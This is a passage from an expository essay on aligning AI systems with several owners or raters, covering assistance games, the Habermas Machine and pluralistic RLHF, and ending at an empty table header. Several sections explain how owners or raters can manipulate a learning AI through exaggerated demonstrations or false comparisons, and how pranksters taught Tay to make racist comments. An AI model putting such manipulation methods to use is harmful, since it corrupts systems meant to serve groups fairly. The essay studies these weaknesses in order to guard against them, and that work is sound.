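The new weights make the robot give the cake to whoever won the bet. After rain, giving the cake to Ana scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Ben scores 0.1 × 30 = 3.

No fixed weights can let both owners expect 27. If Ana's weight is always *r*, the robot compares 30*r* for giving her the cake, 20 for splitting it, and 30(1 − *r*) for giving it to Ben. None of these depends on the weather, so the robot will give Ana the cake if *r* is above ⅔, give it to Ben if *r* is below ⅓, and split it if *r* is in between. At exactly ⅔ or ⅓, two options tie and the robot could let the weather decide between them, but one owner would then never get more than half the cake and could expect at most 20.

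We can still describe Ana and Ben as a single owner, but a peculiar one. In their proof, Critch and Russell treat the robot as if it served one person who doesn't know which of two worlds is real. In one world, Ana's beliefs are true and the robot should maximise her utility. In the other, the same goes for Ben. Rain then counts as evidence about whose wishes matter. Critch admits that this reading is a bit unnatural because it mixes up facts and values, but he thinks it might resemble how people feel when they "find" the answer to a moral question. Ana and Ben therefore reduce to one principal only if a principal may reason this way. A conclusion that assumes Steve keeps his values separate from his weather forecasts may not hold for them.

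If Ana and Ben disagree this strongly about ten separate days, and Ana is right each time, the ratio of their weights becomes 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. Ben's wishes, including those about himself, then count for almost nothing. He would have agreed to this in advance because he expected the weights to shift in his favour.

The bet's benefit to them is also doubtful. Anyone who gives rain a probability *q* expects Ana to get 30*q* and Ben to get 30(1 − *q*), for a total of 30 whatever *q* is. Splitting the cake gives a total of 40. Ana and Ben like the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong about the weather. Critch and Russell assume that Ana and Ben have already discussed their disagreement and won't change their minds.

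An AI following CEV would have less of this problem. Extrapolated people would know whatever the AI knows, and the more their beliefs agree, the closer the case comes to Harsanyi's. The shifting weights matter more for an AI that acts on its owners' actual beliefs and preferences.

Critch wants to make sharing attractive to people who might otherwise compete. He imagines two nations that could own a powerful AI together or race to build rival ones. In terms of the cake, suppose each side believes it has a five-in-six chance of winning a race for the whole thing, which makes racing worth 25. Each side would rather race than split the cake, which is worth 20, but would prefer the bet, which is worth 27, to racing. However, once it has rained, Ben gets nothing from the agreement, and Critch and Russell accept that the scheme works only if the losers still honour it. Desai, Critch and Russell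 (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind but tested it only in a simple environment.

### One owner who teaches

These results assume that the robot already knows its owners' utility functions. A real assistant has to learn them, and the standard model of how it might do so is the *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. In the version in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), they take turns:

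1. The robot starts with a belief about what its owner might want, and the owner knows what that belief is.
2. The owner does something.
3. The robot revises its belief in the light of what the owner did, and then acts.
4. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the owner really wants.

Suppose Steve wants his books sorted by colour. Working alone, he would start with the nearest pile. With the robot watching, he might first put two red books of very different sizes side by side, because this rules out sorting by size. That is slower for him but teaches the robot more. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger versions of the game and found solutions in which the human teaches like this and the robot interprets the teaching correctly. Steve has no reason to mislead the robot,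 because its mistakes reduce his own reward.

Even this case is far from solved. Earlier work mostly used small grid worlds with unrealistic goals and about ten or fewer unknown quantities. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a much larger environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a repeated version of the game. It also proves that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible result over the long run. Both 2026 papers still model one human and one assistant.

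### Several owners who exaggerate

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) give the robot several owners. It watches them all, infers what each one wants, and tries to maximise their total reward. Each owner cares only about their own reward, so the owners no longer share a goal with the robot or with each other.

Suppose Ana likes a room at 18 degrees and Ben likes it at 22, and each one's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from their ideal. Their robot watches how they set the thermostat and then takes over. If both are honest, the robot will choose 20, which minimises their total discomfort. But if Ben sets the thermostat to 26 while the robot is watching, the robot will average 18 and 26 and give him exactly the 22 he wanted. Ana can respond by setting the thermostat to 10, which brings the average back to 18, and Ben can then go to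 34.

In a second paper under the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give a general method for lying to a common type of robot that learns by matching its behaviour to the average of what people show it. With *N* owners, the liar should aim for *N* times what they want, minus the total of what the others have shown. For Ben's first lie, this is 2 × 22 − 18 = 26. They also prove that a computer can find the best lie quickly, so the difficulty of working one out won't stop people from lying.

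Some pairs of owners have no reason to lie. In the first paper's experiment, two simulated owners demonstrated routes across a small grid. The second owner did best by taking the route it really liked when the two owners' tastes overlapped, but a misleading route did better when their tastes had nothing in common.

Complete honesty would still leave a problem that a single owner doesn't create. Suppose Ana and Ben each choose dinner several times while the robot watches, and it then has to pick one dish for good. The numbers are Fickinger and colleagues':

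| | Fish | Soup | Pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Soup is best for the two of them together, but Ana always chooses fish and Ben always chooses pie, so the robot never sees anyone choose soup. It loses 0.2 at every dinner, however long it watched beforehand. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot that watches and then copies loses nothing if it has one owner who always chooses their favourite, but with several owners the loss can grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

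### Why honesty is hard to guarantee

Better engineering can't entirely remove the incentive to lie. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any voting rule that can pick any of at least three outcomes, doesn't use chance, and allows people to have any preferences. If nobody can ever gain by misrepresenting their preferences under such a rule, the rule must make one person a dictator.

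Fickinger and colleagues apply this to robots that learn from several people. If the owners care much more about what the robot will do later than about what they do while it watches, only two kinds of non-random robot give them no reason to scheme. One obeys a single owner, and the other considers only two courses of action.

If the robot can use chance, it can also choose an owner at random and obey that person. This is the random dictator rule again, which gives people no reason to lie but leaves everyone at risk that the robot picks someone cruel.

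The theorem isn't a problem when the robot has only one owner, because the robot is meant to obey that owner as a dictator. This is a sharp difference between serving one person and serving several, but Cederborg is worried about a different one, since the dangers he describes would remain even if everyone were honest.

### Making lies expensive

Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot learn from behaviour that has consequences for the person. For example, Ben has to sit in the room while the robot watches, and he would be uncomfortable at 26 degrees. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism *collegial* if the owners get a large enough share of their reward from their own actions.

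Let *β* be how much an owner cares about the results of their own demonstration, compared with what the robot does afterwards. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if rewards are whole numbers no higher than *M*, honesty is always best when *β* is greater than *M*. For a single decision, this is because a lie reduces the owner's reward from their own demonstration by at least one unit. Weighted by *β*, that loss is more than *M*, and the owner can gain at most *M* from the robot. If rewards needn't be whole numbers, *β* must be greater than *M*/*γ*, where *γ* is the smallest gap between any owner's best reward and their next best. With rewards up to 10 and a gap of 0.1, *β* would have to exceed 100.

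Smaller stakes also reduce the incentive to vote tactically. When three people vote on three options, tactical voting can be worthwhile for one third of all possible preferences if casting a vote has no direct consequences of its own. That share falls to one ninth if each voter's own choice matters to them as much as the final outcome.

Fickinger and colleagues' real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from what people wrote to it. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. The researchers think this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where the pranksters would have faced consequences for writing such things.

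They also have a partial answer to the dinner problem. The robot lets each owner choose repeatedly, but serves a dish only the first time that owner asks for it. Ana gets her fish once and must then choose soup and pie, so the robot learns her whole ranking. A dish scores 1 for being someone's first choice, ½ for second and ⅓ for third. Half the time the robot chooses completely at random, and otherwise it picks a dish with probability proportional to its score.

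For Ana and Ben, fish and pie each score 1⅓ and soup scores 1, so the robot serves soup only about 30% of the time. The guarantee is that, even in the worst case, the best option's total exceeds the robot's expected total by a factor that grows no faster than √(*M* log *M*), where *M* is now the number of options. This guarantee is useful for a short menu, but much less so for an AI with an enormous number of options.

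The collegial guarantees suit a shared office robot because its owners do most of their own work. They weaken as the AI grows more powerful, because what people do for themselves matters less compared with what the AI will do. If a sovereign AI were about to reorganise the world, Ben would accept a month at 26 degrees to influence it.

### Honest raters and good results

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) finds the same conflict in a standard way of training AI systems on people's comparisons of possible outputs. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting. Existing methods aren't, and a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the rater does this by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about.

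With *k* raters, however, any strategyproof method may achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible average reward. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, so the method must either obey one rater or choose between two fixed options. Ensuring honesty doesn't reduce the reward when there is one rater, but with ten, the average reward may be only a tenth of the best possible.

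Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this worst case by using medians. Suppose Steve joins Ana and Ben and likes the room at 21 degrees. A robot that chose the middle of 18, 21 and 22 would set the room to 21, and Ben couldn't change that by asking for 26. Their algorithm estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic plausible medians.

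This makes lying nearly pointless if there is enough data, but the guarantee relies on the assumption that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. That assumption is reasonable for a room's temperature and lighting but not for a budget, where more money for one thing means less for another, and people often quarrel over such trade-offs. The guarantee also requires more comparisons from each rater as the group grows. One part of the bound on lost reward is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of raters and *n* is the number of comparisons each one makes. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part from growing.

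### Which case to solve first

Kosoy thinks aligning an AI with many users is an important problem, but that it seems reasonable to solve the single-user case first. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who wrote *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, doubts that a single-user solution would help much with groups.

A commenter argued to Miller for Kosoy's order because, in their view, aligning an AI with a single person is much harder than extending that solution to a group, and so should come first and get most of the effort. Miller suspected that extending it to a group was harder. He argued that once many people with different aims can form factions and change sides, the game theory quickly becomes too complicated for an assistance game to handle.

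He was thinking of AIs that serve several people, rather than one user or all of humanity. A home robot might serve two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. An AI that gives tactical advice to an army platoon might learn from the lieutenant and the sergeants, who all want to win and survive but have different career interests and disagree about how much risk to take. The officials who bought it, the ordinary soldiers and the civilians nearby would have no part in teaching it.

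The formal results support Kosoy on the engineering. If researchers can't get a robot to pursue one known utility function reliably, they can't get it to pursue a weighted sum either. But Miller is right about learning what people want. The single-owner methods rely on the owner being a willing teacher, and this assumption fails when there is a second owner. Extending the methods to a group therefore means replacing a part that worked for one owner, as well as adding an aggregation rule.

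Kosoy sees this difficulty. Besides an AI lawyer for each person, she has suggested reliable lie detectors and learning from how people behaved before they had any reason to perform for an AI. She doubts that past behaviour contains enough information. She adds that most known ways of making people honest rely on payments, which don't seem to apply here. A powerful AI could make money worthless, and Ben would hardly care about a fine if he had just won control of the future.

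The order also affects who holds power in the meantime. The first people to control a powerful single-user AI would not need to wait for a fair way of combining everyone's wishes, and Kosoy acknowledges that they might impose their own. This is a reason to work on the group case early, even if the single-user case is harder.

### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the starting point of both sides of this argument. It denies that serving one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and so also denies that serving several people means satisfying a combination of theirs.

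Their doubts apply even to a single owner. Steve may care about his career and his friendships without having a fixed rate at which he would trade one for the other, so no single utility function would capture what he values. His preferences also change over time and between settings, so it isn't clear which ones an assistant should match. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that people form their preferences partly through dealing with AI systems. A shared robot might therefore settle the thermostat dispute by gradually teaching Ana to like warm rooms.

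Aligning an assistant is harder when it has several owners. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the preferences people report may not reflect their welfare or what they would find acceptable. Combining those preferences can also mix different kinds of judgement. If one rater marks an answer down for rudeness and another marks it down for being false, the total score doesn't distinguish the two complaints. They also object that maximising a combined preference is computationally intractable and gives people reasons to lie about their preferences. Finally, they argue that a single combined standard is poorly suited to the many ways people use AI.

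They propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a relevant stake would negotiate and agree on the standards. For Miller's family, these might require the robot to keep the toddler safe whatever the toddler wants, refuse to spy on the teenager for a parent, and treat the grandparent with respect. The family could agree on these standards even if they still disagreed about what to have for dinner. Ben would also gain less by lying about what he likes, since a standard against spying doesn't depend on how strongly he wants to spy.

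People still have to choose an aggregation rule to settle on the standards. If a majority decides, Dave's neighbours could write a rule about knuckles. If everyone must agree, Dave is safe, but a parent who insists on spying can block the rule against it. Negotiators can also exaggerate. But people who want different things can often accept the same rules, as opposing teams do, so they may have less to fight over.

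The proposal treats individuals and groups alike. An assistant that belongs only to Steve should also meet the standards for an assistant, so it might refuse to help him harm Ana. This would answer much of Ana's objection to an AI that serves one person and much of Dave's objection to an AI that serves everyone.

However, it depends on having many AI systems with limited roles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explicitly reject the aim of aligning one powerful AI with the preferences of all humanity. A sovereign AI's role would be to decide what happens to everyone, so the people negotiating its standards would have to settle nearly everything they disagree about.

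## An AI that drafts statements for a group: the Habermas Machine

Most assistants with several owners exist only as mathematical models, but researchers at Google DeepMind have built a system to serve a group and tested it on thousands of people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) calls it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The machine takes several people's opinions on a political question and writes a paragraph that they should all be able to endorse. It is a Group AI in a modest sense, since its goal is to write what a group would approve, and it needs a rule for when members disagree.

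### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose Steve, Ana, Ben and two others are discussing whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. One round takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, about 65 words on average.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements from the five opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
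4. A voting rule combines the five predicted rankings and picks one draft. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
5. The five people rank these four statements themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Everyone privately criticises the winning statement. The machine drafts again with the criticisms included, and the group ranks the new statements.
7. Each person says whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

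The members never speak to each other. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings.

Most of the votes are therefore guesses. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts the machine with systems that ask people for their preferences directly. A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), warns that the predicting model may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Steve sees only drafts that have won a predicted vote, so if the model misreads him, he may never see the draft he would have liked best.

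### What the voting rule guarantees

The machine uses the Schulze method, which meets the Condorcet criterion, so a draft that beats every other draft head-to-head wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories and ranks each chain by its narrowest victory. Suppose that out of 100 people, 70 prefer draft A to B, 68 prefer B to C, and 62 prefer C to A. C beats A directly with 62 votes, but the chain from A through B to C has a narrowest victory of 68 votes, so A wins.

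The method also has *independence of clones*. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other, and adding more of them doesn't change whether any other option wins. This is useful because a language model tends to produce many drafts with nearly the same content, which would split the vote under plurality voting.

Neither guarantee protects a minority. If three of the five people slightly prefer a draft that belittles the other two, that draft wins, as the harm did in the 51% case. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) shows that independence of clones can make this more likely. In its example, the language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, the method treats them as a single option, and the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it.

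A predecessor of the machine scored drafts by predicted approval, and its designers tried several ways of combining the scores, from adding them up to considering only the most dissatisfied member. Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that using such scores requires comparing how strongly different people feel and may reward members who exaggerate. Rankings avoid this comparison because they ignore strength of feeling.

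### Against human mediators

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK in total. To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member in each the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no round of criticism.

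Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human-written one 56% of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, with the odds of a higher rating about 1.36 times as great. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tend to favour longer statements, but the difference in endorsement remained after the researchers allowed for length. The machine therefore had a small advantage over amateur writers. A separate panel of 155 raters found its statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

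Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform. The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The assembly discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and the results were similar. All the groups were small, every participant lived in the UK, and the researchers had removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Nobody heard expert testimony, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does nothing to inform participants.

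### How much more people agreed

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60.

| Participants | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| First main set of groups | +8.6 |
| Second main set | +9.3 |
| Third main set | +5.9 |
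| Groups who only read and rated each other's opinions | −0.5 (not statistically significant) |

When one person in a group of five changes sides, the score moves by 40 points, so a rise of eight points is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In the first set, the share of groups in which everyone was on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The last row of the table suggests that reading other people's opinions wasn't enough to cause the change. The language model may not have been essential, because in an exploratory analysis, views converged to a similar extent in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

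### Agreement that hides disagreement

A group counts as unanimous in these figures if everyone is on the same side, even if one member agrees strongly, another only slightly, and their reasons are incompatible. Critics worry that the statement can also hide disagreement by giving people words they can all accept.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes several such criticisms. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández object that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of public decisions. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* makes the related argument that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends, and that people who never meet can't form them.

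Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement needn't express a single view. It can report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and people may endorse it as the result of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. That is a good answer when the statement records the dispute. But the machine selects drafts by predicting how people will rank them, and this process doesn't require a draft to mention a disagreement people would rather not read about.

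Participants' reports suggest that many disagreements survived. After 60% of rounds, people said their view hadn't changed. Yet after two-thirds of rounds, they chose the group's final statement, rather than their original opinion, as the best expression of what they now thought. Some must have found that the statement put their existing view better than they had, while others may have accepted it because it committed them to less.

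### Why nobody came to harm

The Schulze method would allow the harm in the 51% case if a powerful AI used it, but in these experiments the worst possible result was a bad paragraph. Steve could criticise the paragraph and give it a low rating, and his life would be the same as before. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's outputs as proposals that people can approve or reject, and say the system isn't meant to make binding policy.

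The options on offer also limited the damage. The drafting model was trained on statements that people liked, so it was unlikely to write drafts attacking a member of the group. The questions were about public policy, and few gave Ana a reason to express a wish about Steve in particular.

They did concern other people. In the citizens' assembly, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Such policies would affect asylum seekers and prisoners, whether or not anyone like them took part. If a government automatically enacted whatever statement won, the same software would make law for millions of people, and Steve could no longer reject the result by ignoring it. The experiment doesn't show whether the voting rule would be safe if its results became law. It shows that a rule that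 would be dangerous for a sovereign AI can be harmless when people decide what to do with its output.

### Larger groups and absent members

Tessler and colleagues think newer language models could take in a thousand opinions at once. But in 2026 they warned that statements for very large groups might become short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the statements reflected what people had written. Their 2026 paper suggests working in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table and then look for common ground among those statements.

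This would be easier to check, but it could omit a minority's view. Suppose 20% of residents hold an unusual view and two of them sit at each table. If each table's statement follows its majority, none of the 100 statements will express the view, and the next stage will have no record of it. The view would survive only if every table's statement reported the dissent.

People would also have to want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a separate study in which people were less willing to join deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. No voting rule can give weight to the views of sceptics who don't take part.

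A successor system tries to include people who don't have time to attend a deliberation. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has an AI agent that interviews them, remembers their views and deliberates on their behalf. The agents write candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks one. This resembles a small, working version of Parliamentarian CEV, though its delegates can't bargain and are far from perfect.

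The agents made people sound alike. On a standard measure of similarity between texts, where 1 is the highest score, opinions that agents wrote unprompted averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions began with the same phrase. Users could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site did so. A user's unusual view could therefore easily be lost before the voting began.

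Low and colleagues also found a conflict between statements that people recognise as their own and statements specific enough to act on. They compared ten ways of producing a statement, using two language models as judges. The website's own method scored highest for representing people, but the two judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific. A single model asked to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether its specific statements still represented people. One preferred them to a plain summary 26% of the time, and the other 87%. The comparison covered only ten deliberations, so it is weak evidence about how severe the conflict is.

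### The weight of a dissenting opinion

To find out how the Habermas Machine treats people who disagree, Tessler and colleagues used software that turns a text into numbers representing its meaning. They used these numbers to place each opinion and group statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". The positions of people's written opinions matched their own ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. The researchers then worked out what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce a group statement's position on the line.

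The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of a group's members (29%). After the round of criticism, the weight rose to 0.36 (standard error 0.03). If majority opinions were scored +1 and minority opinions −1, the average statement would move from +0.42 to +0.28. The weight probably rose because the first statement leaned towards the majority, the dissenters objected, and the machine used their objections in revising it.

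Vagueness could produce some of the same effect. A statement that avoided the question would sit near the middle of the line and seem to give the minority a weight of 0.5. However, participants preferred the revised statements to the first ones about two-thirds of the time, and in a control experiment they ranked revisions that used the criticisms above statements that ignored them.

Dissenters gained influence over the wording, but people's opinions moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no sign that statements leaning towards the majority caused this movement.

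These results show that, on average, dissenters in small groups received their share of influence over a text, and somewhat more once they had objected to a draft. But an average weight of 0.36 could include some groups in which one person's objection changed nothing, and the voting rule would allow that.

To get a guarantee that holds in every group, Chooi and colleagues propose the *proportional veto core*, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A set of members making up a share *t* of the group can block a statement if they all prefer more than 1 − *t* of the possible statements to it. For example, a fifth of the group can block a statement if they all prefer more than 80% of the possible statements to it. In the example with 99 neutral statements and one insult, any minority larger than 1% can block the insult. A simple procedure comes close to this guarantee. It draws a large sample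 of drafts, then repeatedly picks a random member to strike out the draft they like least, until one remains.

The veto protects individuals less as the group grows. One person in 8 billion can block only the options they rank in the worst eight-billionth. The sampling procedure allows a margin of error *ε*, and any minority whose share of the group is no larger than *ε* loses its veto. The number of drafts needed grows at least as fast as 1/*ε*², so protecting one person in 8 billion would take at least on the order of 10¹⁹ drafts. The method could help a dissenter in a town meeting, but it would give Steve almost no protection in a group of all humanity.

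## Chat assistants trained on many people's judgements

Everyone who uses the Habermas Machine knows that it is writing for a group. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually talks to one person at a time, and when Steve asks for help with a college application, it tries to help him. But the raters who compared a great many pairs of replies, and the company that wrote the assistant's rules, have already influenced what it treats as a good answer. The assistant therefore fits neither class cleanly, because Steve sets the task, the raters' pooled judgements shape how the assistant does it, and the company limits what he can ask for.

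### How conflicting ratings become one score

Companies commonly train assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which works roughly as follows.

1. The assistant writes two replies to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. After many such comparisons, the company trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give every reply a score that predicts people's choices. If replies A and B score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that someone picks A is *e*ᵃ/(*e*ᵃ + *e*ᵇ).
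3. The company then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly, without letting it drift too far from how it wrote before.

The reward model is given the replies but not who judged them. Suppose 80 out of 100 people always pick reply A and the other 20 always pick reply B. The best-fitting scores put A ahead by ln 4, or about 1.39. One indecisive person who picked A 80% of the time would produce the same scores, so the scores don't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's indecision.

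In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects the ratings but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks replies by Borda count, which here means the share of comparisons each reply wins. The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. Later work builds on this result.

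In their example, a company trains an assistant to advise students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from well-off families. Some replies explain the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poor families. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that 80% of the raters are well off and that they value three replies like this:

| Reply | Value to the well-off 80% | Value to the poorer 20% | Average value | Comparisons won |
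|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.42 | 90% |
| Interview advice | 0.45 | 0 | 0.36 | 40% |
| Grant information | 0.4 | 1 | 0.52 | 20% |

The grant information has the highest average value but wins the fewest comparisons, so the company trains its assistant to leave it out. The well-off raters were only reporting what was useful to them, and nobody meant the poorer students any harm.

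The loss happens because a reply's Borda score equals the average, across raters, of the share of other replies each rater likes less. Each rater can add at most 1 to the total before averaging, however much is at stake for them. One benefit is that Bob, who cares about exactly one outcome, can't take over as he does under equal-variance scaling. But a student who can't afford college without the grant counts for no more than one who slightly prefers reading about essays. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think giving extreme preferences more weight would always be better, since catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

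Pooling is harmless in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches average utility if people's disagreements are random and have the same spread for every reply. That may be roughly true of preferences about clear writing, but it isn't true when one reply matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. A Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, which Kleine Buening and colleagues later tried to fix by using medians.

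### When raters answer different questions

Hidden context can also come from the instructions that raters receive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that pooling mixes different kinds of judgement, and Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect in an experiment. They used a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

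The model trained only on judgements of harm scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for the combined model. Harmful answers were often very helpful to the person asking, and the single score allowed helpfulness to offset harm.

Their remedy was a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people would disagree about the reply or judge it by different standards. When the researchers ranked replies by the bottom of this range, the better of their two versions scored the harmful answer higher 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%.

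Ranking replies by their lowest plausible score resembles the Rawlsian rule, and it gives a small group of raters something like a veto. Most people would welcome the veto if those raters objected to bomb-making instructions, but not if they objected to any mention of contraception.

### How far users can fall short

The Borda result above assumes that people always pick the reply they value more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that people choose less consistently when the two replies are closer in value to them, and use *β* for how reliably people choose. If a useless reply is worth 0, an ideal one is worth 1, and *β* is 5, a person picks the ideal reply over the useless one 99.3% of the time, but picks a reply worth 0.6 over one worth 0.5 only 62% of the time.

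This inconsistency helps a minority when the majority's preferences are mild. If people in the 51% case choose this way and *β* is 5, members of the bloc, who only mildly prefer the harmful option, pick it slightly more than half the time, while the victims almost never do. The harmful option then gets about 26% of the votes instead of 51%, and loses.

Wavering doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose about 20% of people value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.1. If *β* is 5, the special reply wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and people choose between the other replies at random. The data look like coin tosses, so no training method can find the special reply, even though its average value is 0.2 and that of each other reply is 0.08.

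Gölz and colleagues use examples like this to prove that if each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee that users get close to the best possible average utility. In the worst case, the best possible average is about 2.5 times what users get if *β* is 5, and about 5 times if *β* is 10. Asking the same person about the same pair repeatedly would help, because how often they pick A is a clue to how much better they think it is. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats it would take to rank AI models by average utility.

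RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Suppose that 3% of users value reply B at 1 and replies A and C at 0, while the other 97% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. Suppose also that raters nearly always compare A or B with C. If *β* is 5, B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins 3.2%, so the reward model scores B above A. If the assistant has to stay close to an earlier version that almost never wrote C, it can only choose between A and B, and it chooses B. Users then get an average value of 0.03, when A would have given them 0.19. Pooling favours the minority here because most of the comparisons involved C, a reply the assistant can't give.

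A newer method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, avoids this failure. It looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, as the maximal-lottery rules do for votes. Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst case exactly matches their general limit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also gives this limit as the best possible worst case for rules that use only anonymous comparisons. These results concern populations that researchers constructed to make the methods fail, and nobody has measured how much users of today's assistants lose in this way. The guarantee also concerns the average, so a method could meet it and still serve Steve badly.

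### Different answers for different people

An assistant can give different users different replies. Suppose half the users value short answers at 1 and long ones at 0, and the other half the reverse. If the assistant gives everyone the same mix of short and long answers, the average value is ½, but if it can tell the two groups apart, it can give every user answers worth 1.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this example to introduce a method for training one model to serve several groups that may overlap. The method keeps a separate mix of replies for each group and blends the mixes for all the groups a user belongs to. Each rater answers one comparison, which updates the mix for every group that includes the rater. The method gives each group the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population.

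They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups chosen with the help of a separate sample. For each group, they divided the value of the best single mix by the value of what the group got, so 1 means the group did as well as it could have with one fixed mix. In a second test, a language model given sixteen different personas rated six answers to why the sky is blue.

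| Method | Worst-served group, coffee | Worst-served group, sky answers |
|---|---|---|
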